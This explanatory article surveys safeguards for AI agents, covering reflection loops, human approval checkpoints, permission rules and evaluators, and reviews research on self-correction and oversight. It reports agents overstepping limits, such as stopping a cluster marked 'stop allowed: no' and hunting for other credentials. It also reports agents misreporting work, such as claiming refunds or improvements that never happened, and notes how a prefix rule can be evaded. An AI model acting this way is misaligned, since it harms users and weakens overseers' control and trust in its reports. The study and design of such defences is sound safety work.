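# Reflection, human checkpoints and constraint policies as safeguards for AI agents

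## What are these safeguards, and where do they sit in an agent's loop?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. A tool call is a structured request to read or change something outside the model, such as a shell command, a database write or an email. An agent that misjudges a task can delete data or send a message before anyone has reviewed the action, whereas a person can read a chatbot's wrong answer and ignore it.

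Developers build three main kinds of safeguard around agents. In a reflection loop, a model reviews its earlier output or actions and may revise them. At a checkpoint, the agent pauses until a person approves, edits or rejects what it proposes. A constraint policy sets rules for which actions the agent may take, and software outside the model enforces them.

That software is the harness. It gives the model its tools, runs the model's tool calls and applies the safeguards. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, as a harness in this sense, and explains that without tools the model can only respond with text.

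### One pass through the loop

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, includes an example adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A user tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Local branches exist only on the user's machine, while remote branches are on a shared server where colleagues use them too. The user doesn't specify which branches they mean or what counts as old.

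Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. With the branch request, one pass goes like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message to the user or a tool call. Here it requests a command that lists the remote branches.
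3. The harness runs the command.
4. The harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

On the next pass, the prompt contains the list of branches. The model writes a pattern to match branches that look old and requests a command to delete them from the server. Unless something intervenes, the harness runs that command just as it ran the listing. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call, and an agent may make hundreds of calls before then. The full record of messages, calls and results is called the trajectory.

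*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes the same loop as a control system. At step $t$, the environment is in state $S_t$, and the agent receives only a partial observation $O_t$ of it. The agent updates its memory $M_t$, produces reasoning $Z_t$, and selects an action $A_t$ based on $M_t$ and $Z_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, $S_{t+1} = \text{Env}(S_t, A_t)$, and the agent receives its feedback in the next step.

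Because the agent's observation is partial, a listing of the branches gives it their names but not a colleague's plan to pick one up again on Monday. The world changes only when $A_t$ reaches the environment, so a safeguard must act before then to prevent harm, since afterward it can only detect or repair it.

### Where the safeguards attach

| Point in the loop | Safeguard | In the branch example |
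| :- | :- | :- |
| Before work starts | A person approves a plan | The plan lists the branches to delete, local or remote |
| Before a tool call runs | A gate or a checkpoint | A rule rejects the delete command, or a person reads it and decides |
| After the result comes back | A review of the action | The model compares the remaining branches with the request |
| When the agent is about to finish | A check of the whole job | A script confirms that every protected branch still exists |
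| At any time | A question from the agent | "Do you mean only the branches on your machine?" |

Claude Code has a mechanism for each row. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a plan mode in which the agent explores the code and writes a plan, and the harness ordinarily blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists the points where developers can attach their own checks, including before each tool call, after a call succeeds and when the agent finishes responding.

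A check before the call can act as a gate, which is a deterministic test that allows or rejects one proposed call. Anthropic's example is a short script that searches a proposed shell command for `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. If the script finds that text, it returns a denial, and the harness blocks the call and passes the reason to the model. Otherwise, it returns no decision and the call goes on to the ordinary permission checks.

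Reviewing an action afterwards is more useful if the action can be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can reverse an edit. Its documentation calls these copies "checkpoints", but they don't pause the agent for human review. Anthropic notes that they don't cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. Protecting a remote branch therefore depends mostly on the safeguards that the table lists before the tool call.

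The question in the last row is a form of escalation, in which the agent chooses to hand a decision to a person. It needs no special machinery because, as Bolin points out, the message that ends the loop may be a follow-up question. Claude Code also gives the model a dedicated tool for asking one. This safeguard depends on the model noticing that it lacks something, while the others can run whether or not the model sees a problem.

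### Three ways to meet the same delete command

Suppose the harness prompts the model to review the delete command before running it. The model may narrow the command to local branches because the user never mentioned the server. But it may also approve the command, having just written it from the same information. The review is more likely to catch a mistake if it uses new information, such as the author and date of the last change on each branch. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a method called CRITIC that accepts a revision only after a tool, such as a search engine or code interpreter, has validated it. They also describe Reflexion, which stores written critiques of failed attempts for use in later ones. This might prevent a similar deletion in another repository, but it wouldn't restore the branches already deleted.

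A human checkpoint brings in the user, who is the only one who knows what "old" meant. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness displays the command and waits for the user to approve or reject it. A user who rejects it can attach a comment, which the harness passes to the model as the reason for the denial, as Anthropic explains in its guide to permissions. This safeguard depends on the user reading the command. Even a careful reader may approve more than they intend, because a command built around a pattern doesn't show which branches the pattern matches.

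A constraint policy doesn't need anyone to review a call when it is made. Git, the program that manages the branches, can delete a remote branch through a form of its `push` command, so a rule that blocks every command beginning with `git push` would stop that deletion whatever the model had concluded. Anthropic describes its permission rules as "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". But the `git push` rule would also block pushes the user wants. And because it checks only how the command's text begins, it would miss `git -C . push`, which does the same thing.

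### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic gives four reasons, any of which could explain the delete command: overeager initiative, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. The safeguards work better against some of these than others.

An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one of Anthropic's cases, an agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials to use. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes a starker case in a simulated environment. An agent looking for something to shut down checked a computing cluster and read that another team had reserved it for a customer demonstration, with the entry "stop allowed: no". It considered asking for permission but issued the stop command instead, which succeeded because the simulated tools enforced no permissions. It then reasoned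 that the restriction might have been "a soft limit". A person at a checkpoint could have refused the command, and a gate could have enforced the restriction. Reflection looks like the weaker remedy here, since the agent had already read the restriction and went ahead anyway.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how far an action reaches, for instance by taking a shared branch for its own. Reflection can help in such cases if the review includes looking up the facts. A human approver may well make the same mistake. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that were exactly what the user had requested and that Claude Code's auto mode allowed. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database migration that also dropped three tables. These side effects were not apparent from the request but did appear in a report of the commands'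 effects, and after a block the agent found a safe way to complete each task. For mistakes of this kind, the information the approver sees may matter more than who the approver is.

In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output to divert the agent from its user's task. A model that reviews its own work still has the planted text in its context, so the text may distort the review as well as the action. A constraint policy is the natural defence, because planted text can't alter a deterministic rule. A person at a checkpoint may also spot a command unrelated to the user's request.

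A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice, though it checked for it in every model it released. Reflection and voluntary questions offer little protection here, because both rely on the model's cooperation. Checkpoints and policies still apply as long as the model can't disguise what it is doing. Anthropic's permission classifier is a second model that decides in place of a person whether a call may run. Anthropic therefore instructs it to judge a command by its real effect rather than its surface text.

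Anthropic's own defence in all four cases is to block the action. Blocking doesn't require knowing the agent's motive, but it does require something that can recognise when the user wouldn't want an action, which is often the hard part.

### When the action no longer matches the request

"Low context alignment" means, in practice, that the action an agent proposes no longer matches what the user asked for or authorised, though it can still be related to the goal. For example, deleting remote branches is a way of cleaning up branches, even if the user didn't authorise it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an agent at Anthropic was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control, which would have included much more access than anyone had requested.

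Vague requests make such mismatches more likely. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, including branch cleanup. When the request named its target, the agents made proposals outside the permitted scope for between 0% and 3% of requests. When the request gave only a broad range and left out the word "my", the figure was 31% for Claude Code and Qwen Code and 75% for Codex.

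In many of these cases, no one reading the trajectory could have found the mismatch. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that the agents proposed, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs, such as a rule that only the user's own files were in scope. Yang and colleagues then reran the tasks with the missing rules written into the requests, and none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than what a busy user is likely to type. Still, the result suggests that much of what looks like bad judgement is missing information, which the agent could ask for.

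Stating a limit once may not be enough either. Claude Code summarises long conversations to save space, and Anthropic warns that a limit such as "don't push" can be lost when summarising removes the message that contains it. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

### Misses and false alarms

Two rates measure how well a safeguard separates dangerous actions from harmless ones. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

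When dangerous tool calls are rare, most of the calls a safeguard stops can be harmless, even if its false-alarm rate is low. For example, a hypothetical agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which 20 are dangerous and 980 harmless. A safeguard stops 15 of the dangerous calls and 49 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate is 5/20, or 25%, and its false-alarm rate is 49/980, or 5%, but 49 of the 64 calls it stopped were harmless.

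If the developer then makes the safeguard stricter, so that it stops 19 of the 20 dangerous calls and 196 of the harmless ones, the miss rate falls to 5% and the false-alarm rate rises to 20%. The stricter safeguard catches four more dangerous calls but raises 147 more false alarms. Blocking every call would eliminate misses but make the agent useless, while allowing every call would eliminate false alarms but provide no protection.

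The same tradeoff appears in real systems. In Anthropic's measurements of Claude Code, a fast first filter blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous overeager ones. Adding a slower second stage to recheck flagged calls cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they are based on only 52 real cases.

Miss rates also don't transfer to other kinds of work. Yang and colleagues found miss rates of 54% to 93% for the checkers in their three agents, with Claude Code's at the low end. Their tests mostly involved unstated limits, while Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. A miss rate depends on both the safeguard and the test cases, so readers learn little from a rate quoted without its test cases.

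Neither rate reflects how serious an error is. Every stop takes time and attention, and every omitted stop risks harm, which may be trivial for an edit to a local file but serious for a change to a shared server. The point at which the agent stops also seems to matter. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This gap is consistent with people reading plans more carefully, but it doesn't prove that they do, because most of the prompts probably concern routine commands.

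In auto mode, where the permission classifier replaces most approval prompts, Claude Code nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarification, unless the user's prompt explicitly relies on it. This spares the user some interruptions, but with a request as loose as "clean up old branches", the model can miss the easiest chance to find out which branches the user meant.

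## How does a reflection loop work, and when does it correct errors?

An agent can review its own work without stopping to ask the user a question. A reflection loop helps only if something reveals the error. This may be the model's own judgement or external feedback, meaning information from outside the model such as a failed test, a search result or a person's correction. Much of the research since 2023 has examined how well a loop can correct errors using the model's judgement alone.

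### Three designs from 2023

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave one model all three jobs: writing a draft, criticising it and revising it. For a request $x$, the model $M$ writes a draft $y_0$ and then alternates between two steps:

$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

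Here $fb_t$ is the feedback on draft $y_t$, each $p$ is a prompt with worked examples, and $\|$ joins pieces of text. The revision prompt includes all earlier drafts and feedback so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop stops when the feedback contains no more suggested changes, or after four rounds.

The loop worked well where quality was a matter of degree. It raised GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies from 25.4% to 74.6%. Specific feedback helped more than generic feedback. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback and 31.2 with generic. On mathematics, however, the loop added at most 0.2 percentage points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its answers, although about a quarter of them were wrong. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to 5% or more.

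*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) moved the review to the end of a whole attempt. An agent tries a task, and an evaluator scores the trajectory. Another model call turns the score and the trajectory into a written lesson, such as "look for the lamp before the mug". The harness stores up to three lessons, resets the environment and restarts the agent with the lessons in its prompt.

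The evaluator supplies the information about errors, and Shinn and colleagues used a different one for each kind of task. For household tasks in a text simulation, one evaluator was a simple rule that flagged an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With that rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. For trivia questions, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests and ran its code against them.

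One of their experiments measured the effects of written lessons and tests separately. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt and 68% with both lessons and tests. The rate stayed at 60% with only tests and fell to 52% with only lessons, because without tests the agent couldn't tell when its program was already correct and made harmful edits. The drop is only four problems, but later studies found the same kind of damage on a larger scale.

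Tests that the model writes itself can also mislead it. On one set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion scored slightly below plain GPT-4 (77.1% against 80.1%). On another set, only 1% of the passing programs were wrong, and Reflexion raised the score from 80% to 91%. Reflexion also failed to help on a simulated shopping site. The agent's reflections after failed attempts weren't useful, and Shinn and colleagues ended the experiment after four trials.

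*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which the model uses external tools to review its answer. The model writes an answer, then queries a search engine, runs a program or submits the text to a service that scores toxicity. It includes the result in its critique and revises the answer accordingly. The loop can repeat until the model finds no errors, the answer stops changing or the rounds run out.

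Gou and colleagues also ran the loop without the tools, which shows how much the tools contributed:

| ChatGPT's task | Change with the tool | Change without it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Factual questions (average F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer) | +7.7 points | +2.3 points |
| Chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts | 19.2% to 4.0% | 19.2% to 22.3% |
| Programs that solve maths problems (average accuracy) | +7.0 points | +5.5 points |

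The toxicity result somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the service that gave the feedback also graded the final texts. In the maths tests, ChatGPT surprisingly kept most of its improvement without seeing what its programs did when they ran. An older model, text-davinci-003, was less reliable. On one of the three maths sets, its accuracy rose by 2.1 points with the tool and fell by 1.8 points without it.

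### Revision without the answer key

Later in 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues, showed that some of the reported gains from self-correction depended on access to the correct answers. Reflexion's trivia experiment and similar work had used those answers to decide when to stop revising. Such a loop can fix wrong answers without the risk of spoiling right ones, because it stops revising once an answer is correct.

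Huang and colleagues ran the loop both ways. The model answered a question, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised without it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
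| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Accuracy fell so much on common-sense questions because the wrong options in that test often look plausible, and asking the model to find problems can push it towards one of them. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of only 200 questions, so the smaller differences may be noise. But GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy, and none of the three wordings of the review prompt improved it for either model.

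Part of Self-Refine's success also came from an unclear first prompt. One of its tasks was to write text containing 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly say that the text must include all of them, while the feedback step asked the model to find the missing ones. The loop raised ChatGPT's coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the words, and adding the loop lowered this to 75.1%. For someone building an agent, stating a requirement at the start takes less work than having a reviewer discover it.

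*AhaPro* (November 2026) still describes unaided self-correction as unreliable, but cites evidence that models correct more errors when someone tells them where the error is. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small models, longer self-correction is associated with lower accuracy beyond a certain point.

A stricter review format doesn't necessarily help either. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) required a small model to classify each failure under one of five headings before trying again. Accuracy on 100 difficult questions fell from 50% to 38%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In 96 of its 100 first diagnoses, the model attributed the failure to the format of its answer, which diverted the review from errors in its reasoning. Developers who add a review form should therefore check what the agent writes in it.

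### People and models revising under the same rules

If models revise badly, it might be because revising without help is hard for anyone. Tao, Friedland and colleagues tested this in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) by giving people and models the same two-pass task. In the first pass, a person or model answers a question. In the second, the reviser sees the question again with an earlier answer and its explanation, and may keep or change the answer. The earlier answer can be the reviser's own or come from another person or model. Revisers get no other information.

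In the first of three tasks, participants read 908 film reviews and estimated each one's rating from 1 to 10. The second had 709 multiple-choice mathematics items, in which participants saw an answer, possibly a wrong one, and chose which of four lines of reasoning best supported it. The third had 250 open questions about the chronological order of events. The human participants were non-experts on a crowdwork platform, about 10 to 15 for each task, and four or five of them usually answered each item.

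The table gives the relative improvement from the first pass to the second. For film ratings, this is the reduction in mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between predicted and true ratings. For the other tasks, it is the increase in accuracy.

| Reviser | Film ratings | Multiple-choice maths | Order of events |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| People (average) | +17.8% | +6.0% | +4.7% |
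| Mistral-Large | −5.1% | −1.0% | +1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | −11.5% | 0.0% | −1.6% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | −29.2% | −1.7% | +2.2% |
| GPT-4o | −14.8% | −1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −8.4% | +0.6% | −3.0% |

People improved on all three tasks, while every model got worse at film ratings and changed little on mathematics. But people started with larger errors on the films. Revision reduced their average error from 2.43 to 2.00, while the models started between 1.59 and 2.01, so most models were more accurate before revising than the average person was afterward.

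To compare the tasks on one scale, Tao and colleagues converted the changes into bits of information. They ran each model ten times to estimate the probability $p^{(k)}(y^*)$ that it gives the correct answer $y^*$ after revision $k$. The information gain is then

$$\Delta I^{(k)} = H(y^* \mid p^{(k-1)}) - H(y^* \mid p^{(k)}), \qquad H(y^* \mid p) = -\log_2 p(y^*)$$

If a model answers a question correctly in five runs out of ten before revising and in all ten afterwards, it gains one bit. The gain is zero if revision makes no difference and negative if it makes the correct answer less likely. For film ratings, where a close guess is better than a distant one, the gain is instead $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\text{MSE}_1/\text{MSE}_2)$. For the errors used for the table, that is about −0.18 bits for Claude and +0.14 for people.

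The formula adds no evidence of its own because, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge, it restates the changes in accuracy and error in different units. They also introduce it as an estimate of mutual information, which can't be negative, but many of their results are negative.

Comparing revision with simply asking again is more informative. Tao and colleagues did this over ten runs by having each model answer the questions a second time without seeing its first answer. On film ratings, revision was significantly worse for all five models. On mathematics, it made no significant difference for four models and was worse for Claude. On the order of events, Claude did significantly better when revising (54.8% against 53.0%), and the other four showed no clear difference. Tao and colleagues write that revision produced no significant gain, but their results table includes this one.

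Revision could have failed because the models did not notice which answers were wrong or because they could not find better ones. On mathematics, they changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to tell which were wrong. On film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. Tao and colleagues then told the models whether each maths answer was right or wrong, without giving the correct answer. A model that ruled out its old answer and picked at random among the other three would correct a third of its wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% and Claude 37%. GPT-4o matched chance, while Mistral and Llama corrected only about 17%, often keeping or returning to poor choices even after being told they were wrong. All the models kept at least 97% of their right answers, which accounted for much of the benefit for the weaker models.

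The prompt's wording also mattered. It presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the reviser to agree or disagree, which may have encouraged needless changes. When Tao and colleagues told the models to revise a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and the loss shrank but didn't disappear.

The five main models were old by the time the paper came out in July 2026, but an appendix repeats the maths test with two newer models. GPT-5-mini's score went from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. Both changes are small, and scores varied by up to 0.75 points between runs, but neither model shows any sign of a gain. Tao and colleagues didn't report film ratings for these models, so it's unknown whether the largest failure persists in them.

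### Does a second look need new information?

Tao and colleagues conclude that a model revising without outside help is really generating its answer again. Their argument is that a model produces its first answer from the question, so the answer can't contain any information about the truth that the question lacked. In symbols, if $X$ is the question, $Y$ the correct answer and $A$ the model's first attempt, then

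$$H(Y \mid X, A) = H(Y \mid X)$$

On this view, rereading $A$ can't reduce the uncertainty about $Y$.

The equation is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. A maths problem already determines its answer, so $H(Y \mid X)$ is zero before anyone starts work. A struggling solver lacks the result of a calculation, which more work can supply without new facts. The human participants showed this by improving under the same rules.

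Extra computation can also improve a model's answers without outside input. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer school maths problems several times independently and took the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Accuracy rose from 76.7% with one answer to 82.5% with three and 88.2% with nine. When several copies of the model debated their answers instead, also using nine responses, they reached 83.0%. For this model on this task, independent attempts were a better use of computation than having copies criticise each other's answers.

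The strongest evidence in favour of unaided revision comes from Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They tested models from four families, most of them newer than those in Tao and colleagues' main experiment. One task was Boolean satisfiability, in which a solver must choose true or false for each variable so that a whole logical formula holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. When the models reviewed their own solutions, they removed about two-thirds of their errors on average:

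| Model | First answer | After review |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% |

Reviews also introduced few errors here, turning at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong, compared with as many as 13.25% on one set of general reasoning questions. On that reasoning benchmark, revision tended to help more on subtasks whose answers were easier to check. The strongest model gained little outside the logic task, possibly because it had already checked its work while reasoning. In a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and ended up with a lower score.

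Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with fresh attempts that used the same amount of computation, so part of the gain may come from trying twice. Still, their results rule out a general claim that models can't correct themselves. A model can often catch an error when everything it needs for the check is already in its context.

This distinction also applies to agents. A model can check whether a delete command matches an instruction to touch only local branches, because both are in its context. It can't work out from the same text whether a colleague still needs a branch. More reflection also wouldn't reliably reveal the unstated rules that agents broke in the permission tests by Yang and colleagues. In both cases, the agent has to look up the missing information or ask.

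### Training a model to repair its tool calls

All these experiments prompted a model to review its work, but developers can also train the skill. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) lists two methods, SCoRe and S²R, that use reinforcement learning to improve how models correct their answers. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, applied the idea to tool calls.

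The training data were built from correct sequences of tool calls, broken in four ways: calling a tool too early, repeating a call, choosing the wrong tool or corrupting the arguments. Another model then simulated the error message each broken call would produce. The data pair each failure with a short, human-edited diagnosis and the correct call. Training rewarded the model for a diagnosis close to the reference and for a call that exactly matched the correct one.

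Su and colleagues tested three small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often each one repaired a broken call in one attempt, and how often it completed conversations that required several rounds of tool use:

| Model | Repairs, before and after training | Conversations, before and after training |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% to 4.7% | 5.1% to 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.4% to 9.3% | 11.0% to 14.9% |
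| Qwen3-4B | 9.6% to 14.9% | 16.3% to 20.8% |

Without training, a reflection prompt raised Llama's repair rate only from 0.7% to 1.5%, so the training clearly helped. But the trained models still failed most of the time. The repair test also used the same kinds of artificial failure as the training. Larger models may have less to gain.

The feedback here is external, because the model sees an error message before it reflects. The method therefore suits calls that fail. A call that deletes the wrong branch usually succeeds and returns no error, so the trained model has nothing to diagnose. The reward also discourages the model from stopping, because every training example contains a correct call and the scoring rule penalises a model that makes none. The trained agent may recover from errors more often but be no more likely to recognise when it should leave a task alone.

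Reflection can also change an agent's process substantially while changing its output only modestly. Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026) found this in *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* when they added model-written reflections to an agent they had built to search research papers for the datasets they mention. They used a small model, a single run and no complete answer key, so the result provides little evidence about accuracy. It does show why extensive review in a trajectory isn't evidence that the review worked.

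### Reviewing an action before taking it

For safety, reflection is most useful just before an action that can't be undone. The experiments on mathematics, film ratings and broken tool calls don't measure this, because they score whether an answer or call is correct, not whether an agent refrains from acting.

*SEAM* (November 2026) comes closer. It tests computer-use agents, which operate software through its screens. In each task, the agent reads a request, fills in a form and confirms it, but one of the pages records a fact about a person that makes the confirmation harmful. To find out whether the models could recognise the problem, the experimenters also showed them the same pages separately and asked what was recorded about the person, whether anything should stop the confirmation, and whether to proceed.

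The models flagged the harm when asked, but often confirmed the form when doing the task. When they worked without written reasoning, they never mentioned the crucial fact in 98.8% of the harmful runs. Written reasoning made some difference but didn't reliably prevent the harm. One agent wrote that it had found "a potential safety issue", but confirmed anyway and reported success without telling the user about the issue. The agent that shut down a reserved computing cluster in *The Agent Knew* behaved similarly. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) had raised the same concern a year earlier.

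In these cases, unlike the failure that Huang and colleagues studied, where the review didn't find the error, the model can identify the problem, but doing so doesn't control its actions. A better critique would fix this only if the harness also acted on it. For example, the harness could put the "proceed or stop" question in a separate model call and refuse to run the action if the answer is "stop".

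Such a check would also block some legitimate work, so a fair test has to count the tasks it blocks as well as the harm it prevents. *AURA-Eval* (2026) offers a suitable design. Its scenarios come in pairs with the same underlying goal, and the agent can safely do what the user asked in the first version but not in the second. An agent that always goes ahead will cause harm in the second version, while one that always stops will fail the user in the first.

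An agent can also do more than act or stop. *CASEL* (2026) describes a controller that estimates how likely a proposed call is to be wrong and how bad the consequences would be, and multiplies the two. It can then run the call, verify it, try it in an isolated environment, ask for clarification, request approval or abstain. This lets the agent turn to a person when only a person has the missing fact.

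## Who should judge whether an agent's work is finished?

By default, the agent decides when its work is finished. It stops calling tools and reports that the job is done, but the report can be false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed tasks from simulated customer service, where a database records what happened. In 36% of them, the agent claimed to have completed an action, such as a refund, that it hadn't. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to justify the claim in its written reasoning without checking it.

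A check at the end of the work is meant to catch such claims before anyone relies on them. For this check, developers can use the agent itself, a second model that reads the trajectory, executable tests, or an evaluator with its own access to the outside world.

### Four kinds of evaluator

In Codex, the working agent decides whether its work is finished, but it must check evidence first. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains that a user can set a goal that persists across turns, such as getting a page to load within a certain time. The harness prompts the agent to compare the goal with evidence such as test results, logs or changed files, and the agent may mark the goal complete only after doing so.

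In Claude Code's version of the feature, the harness sends the goal and the conversation to a second, small and fast model after each turn. This evaluator decides whether the agent has met the goal, should continue or can never succeed. It doesn't run commands or read files, so Anthropic advises users to choose goals that the agent's output can demonstrate. For example, "All tests pass" works if the agent runs the tests, because the results then appear in the conversation.

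Developers can instead have the harness run a script whenever the agent tries to finish. For the branch cleanup, the script could list the branches on the server and confirm that every protected one is still there. The result wouldn't depend on how confident the agent sounded, but the script couldn't determine whether a colleague needed a branch that nobody had thought to protect.

An evaluator with its own access can investigate more freely. Anthropic built one that uses a web browser to click through a newly built app as a user would and also checks the app's database. For other work, the evaluator might read sales records or visitor statistics.

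### An experiment that changed only the evaluator

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, compared three of these arrangements in a small pilot. They kept the agent, its tools and its task the same and changed only the evaluator and its feedback.

The agent edited a web app to persuade more visitors to sign up. A simulator stood in for the visitors. It calculated a probability of signing up from the landing page's size, whether the page had a clear call to action, the number of signup steps and the length of the text. It then counted the signups in a fixed group of simulated visitors. It reused the same random numbers throughout a run, so the count changed only if the app did.

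The simulator ran on a network that the agent couldn't reach. Before each run, Park and Choi confirmed that the agent couldn't fetch a secret string stored there. After every cycle, they searched the agent's output for that string and never found it.

In each cycle, the agent proposed a change and the evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live. After a rejection, the harness restored the previous version and gave the agent the reason. The three evaluators worked as follows:

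- The self-report evaluator accepted a change if the agent had edited files and explained why the edit would help.
- The model judge was a stronger model than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts. Its prompt told it to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions that bloat the page.
- The outside evaluator accepted a change only if the simulator's signup count rose.

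Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but 56% of the changes made no improvement. The app started with an average of 33.3 signups.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes that reduced signups | Best signup count (average) | Final signup count (average) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Agent's self-report | 18 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
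| Model judge | 9 | 4 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside evaluator | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Because the agent always claimed success, the self-report evaluator accepted every change, and the app ended with 19% fewer signups than at its peak. In one run, the agent's first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added praise from customers, an email field and a testimonial, all common marketing advice, and signups fell to 91.

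The model judge was more selective, but four of the nine changes it accepted (44%) were regressions, meaning that they reduced signups. For example, it accepted a new banner and list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, but the larger page reduced signups by 23. The judge accepted five of the eight helpful changes and four of the ten unhelpful ones, a difference that could easily be chance with so few cases.

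The outside evaluator was bound to have a perfect record, since it accepted only changes that raised the number Park and Choi used to measure success. The other two evaluators' error rates are more informative, as are the results of a second task, where success was visible in the app itself. In that task, the agent had to meet five requirements, including an email field, exactly three signup steps and 40 to 80 words of text, and all the evaluators received the list. The model judge made no errors this time, but half the changes accepted on the agent's own report still achieved nothing.

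This contrast supports Park and Choi's view that the judge had lacked evidence, not ability. It isn't a clean test, because counting words and fields is also easier than predicting how visitors will behave. An accident during development also supports their view. In an early version of the second task, the software cut off part of the judge's input, and 17% of the changes the judge accepted were useless. These errors disappeared once the judge received the full text, the exact changes and its earlier verdicts.

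Park and Choi also tested whether the outside evaluator helped mainly by giving the agent signup figures to learn from. In three further runs, they told the agent only whether each change had passed. The final count averaged 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback, so most of the benefit seems to have come from blocking bad changes.

### How far the pilot goes

The pilot used one agent model, one judge model and one open-ended task, with three runs per evaluator. Park and Choi don't claim that the order of the final signup counts would hold in a larger study. They also disclose that they changed their definition of an error after drafting their plan. The original definition covered only accepted changes with exactly zero effect. By that definition, all three evaluators would have scored perfectly on the main task, because every unhelpful change they accepted did harm. The new definition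 is more sensible, but results based on it are weaker evidence because it was chosen after the plan was drafted.

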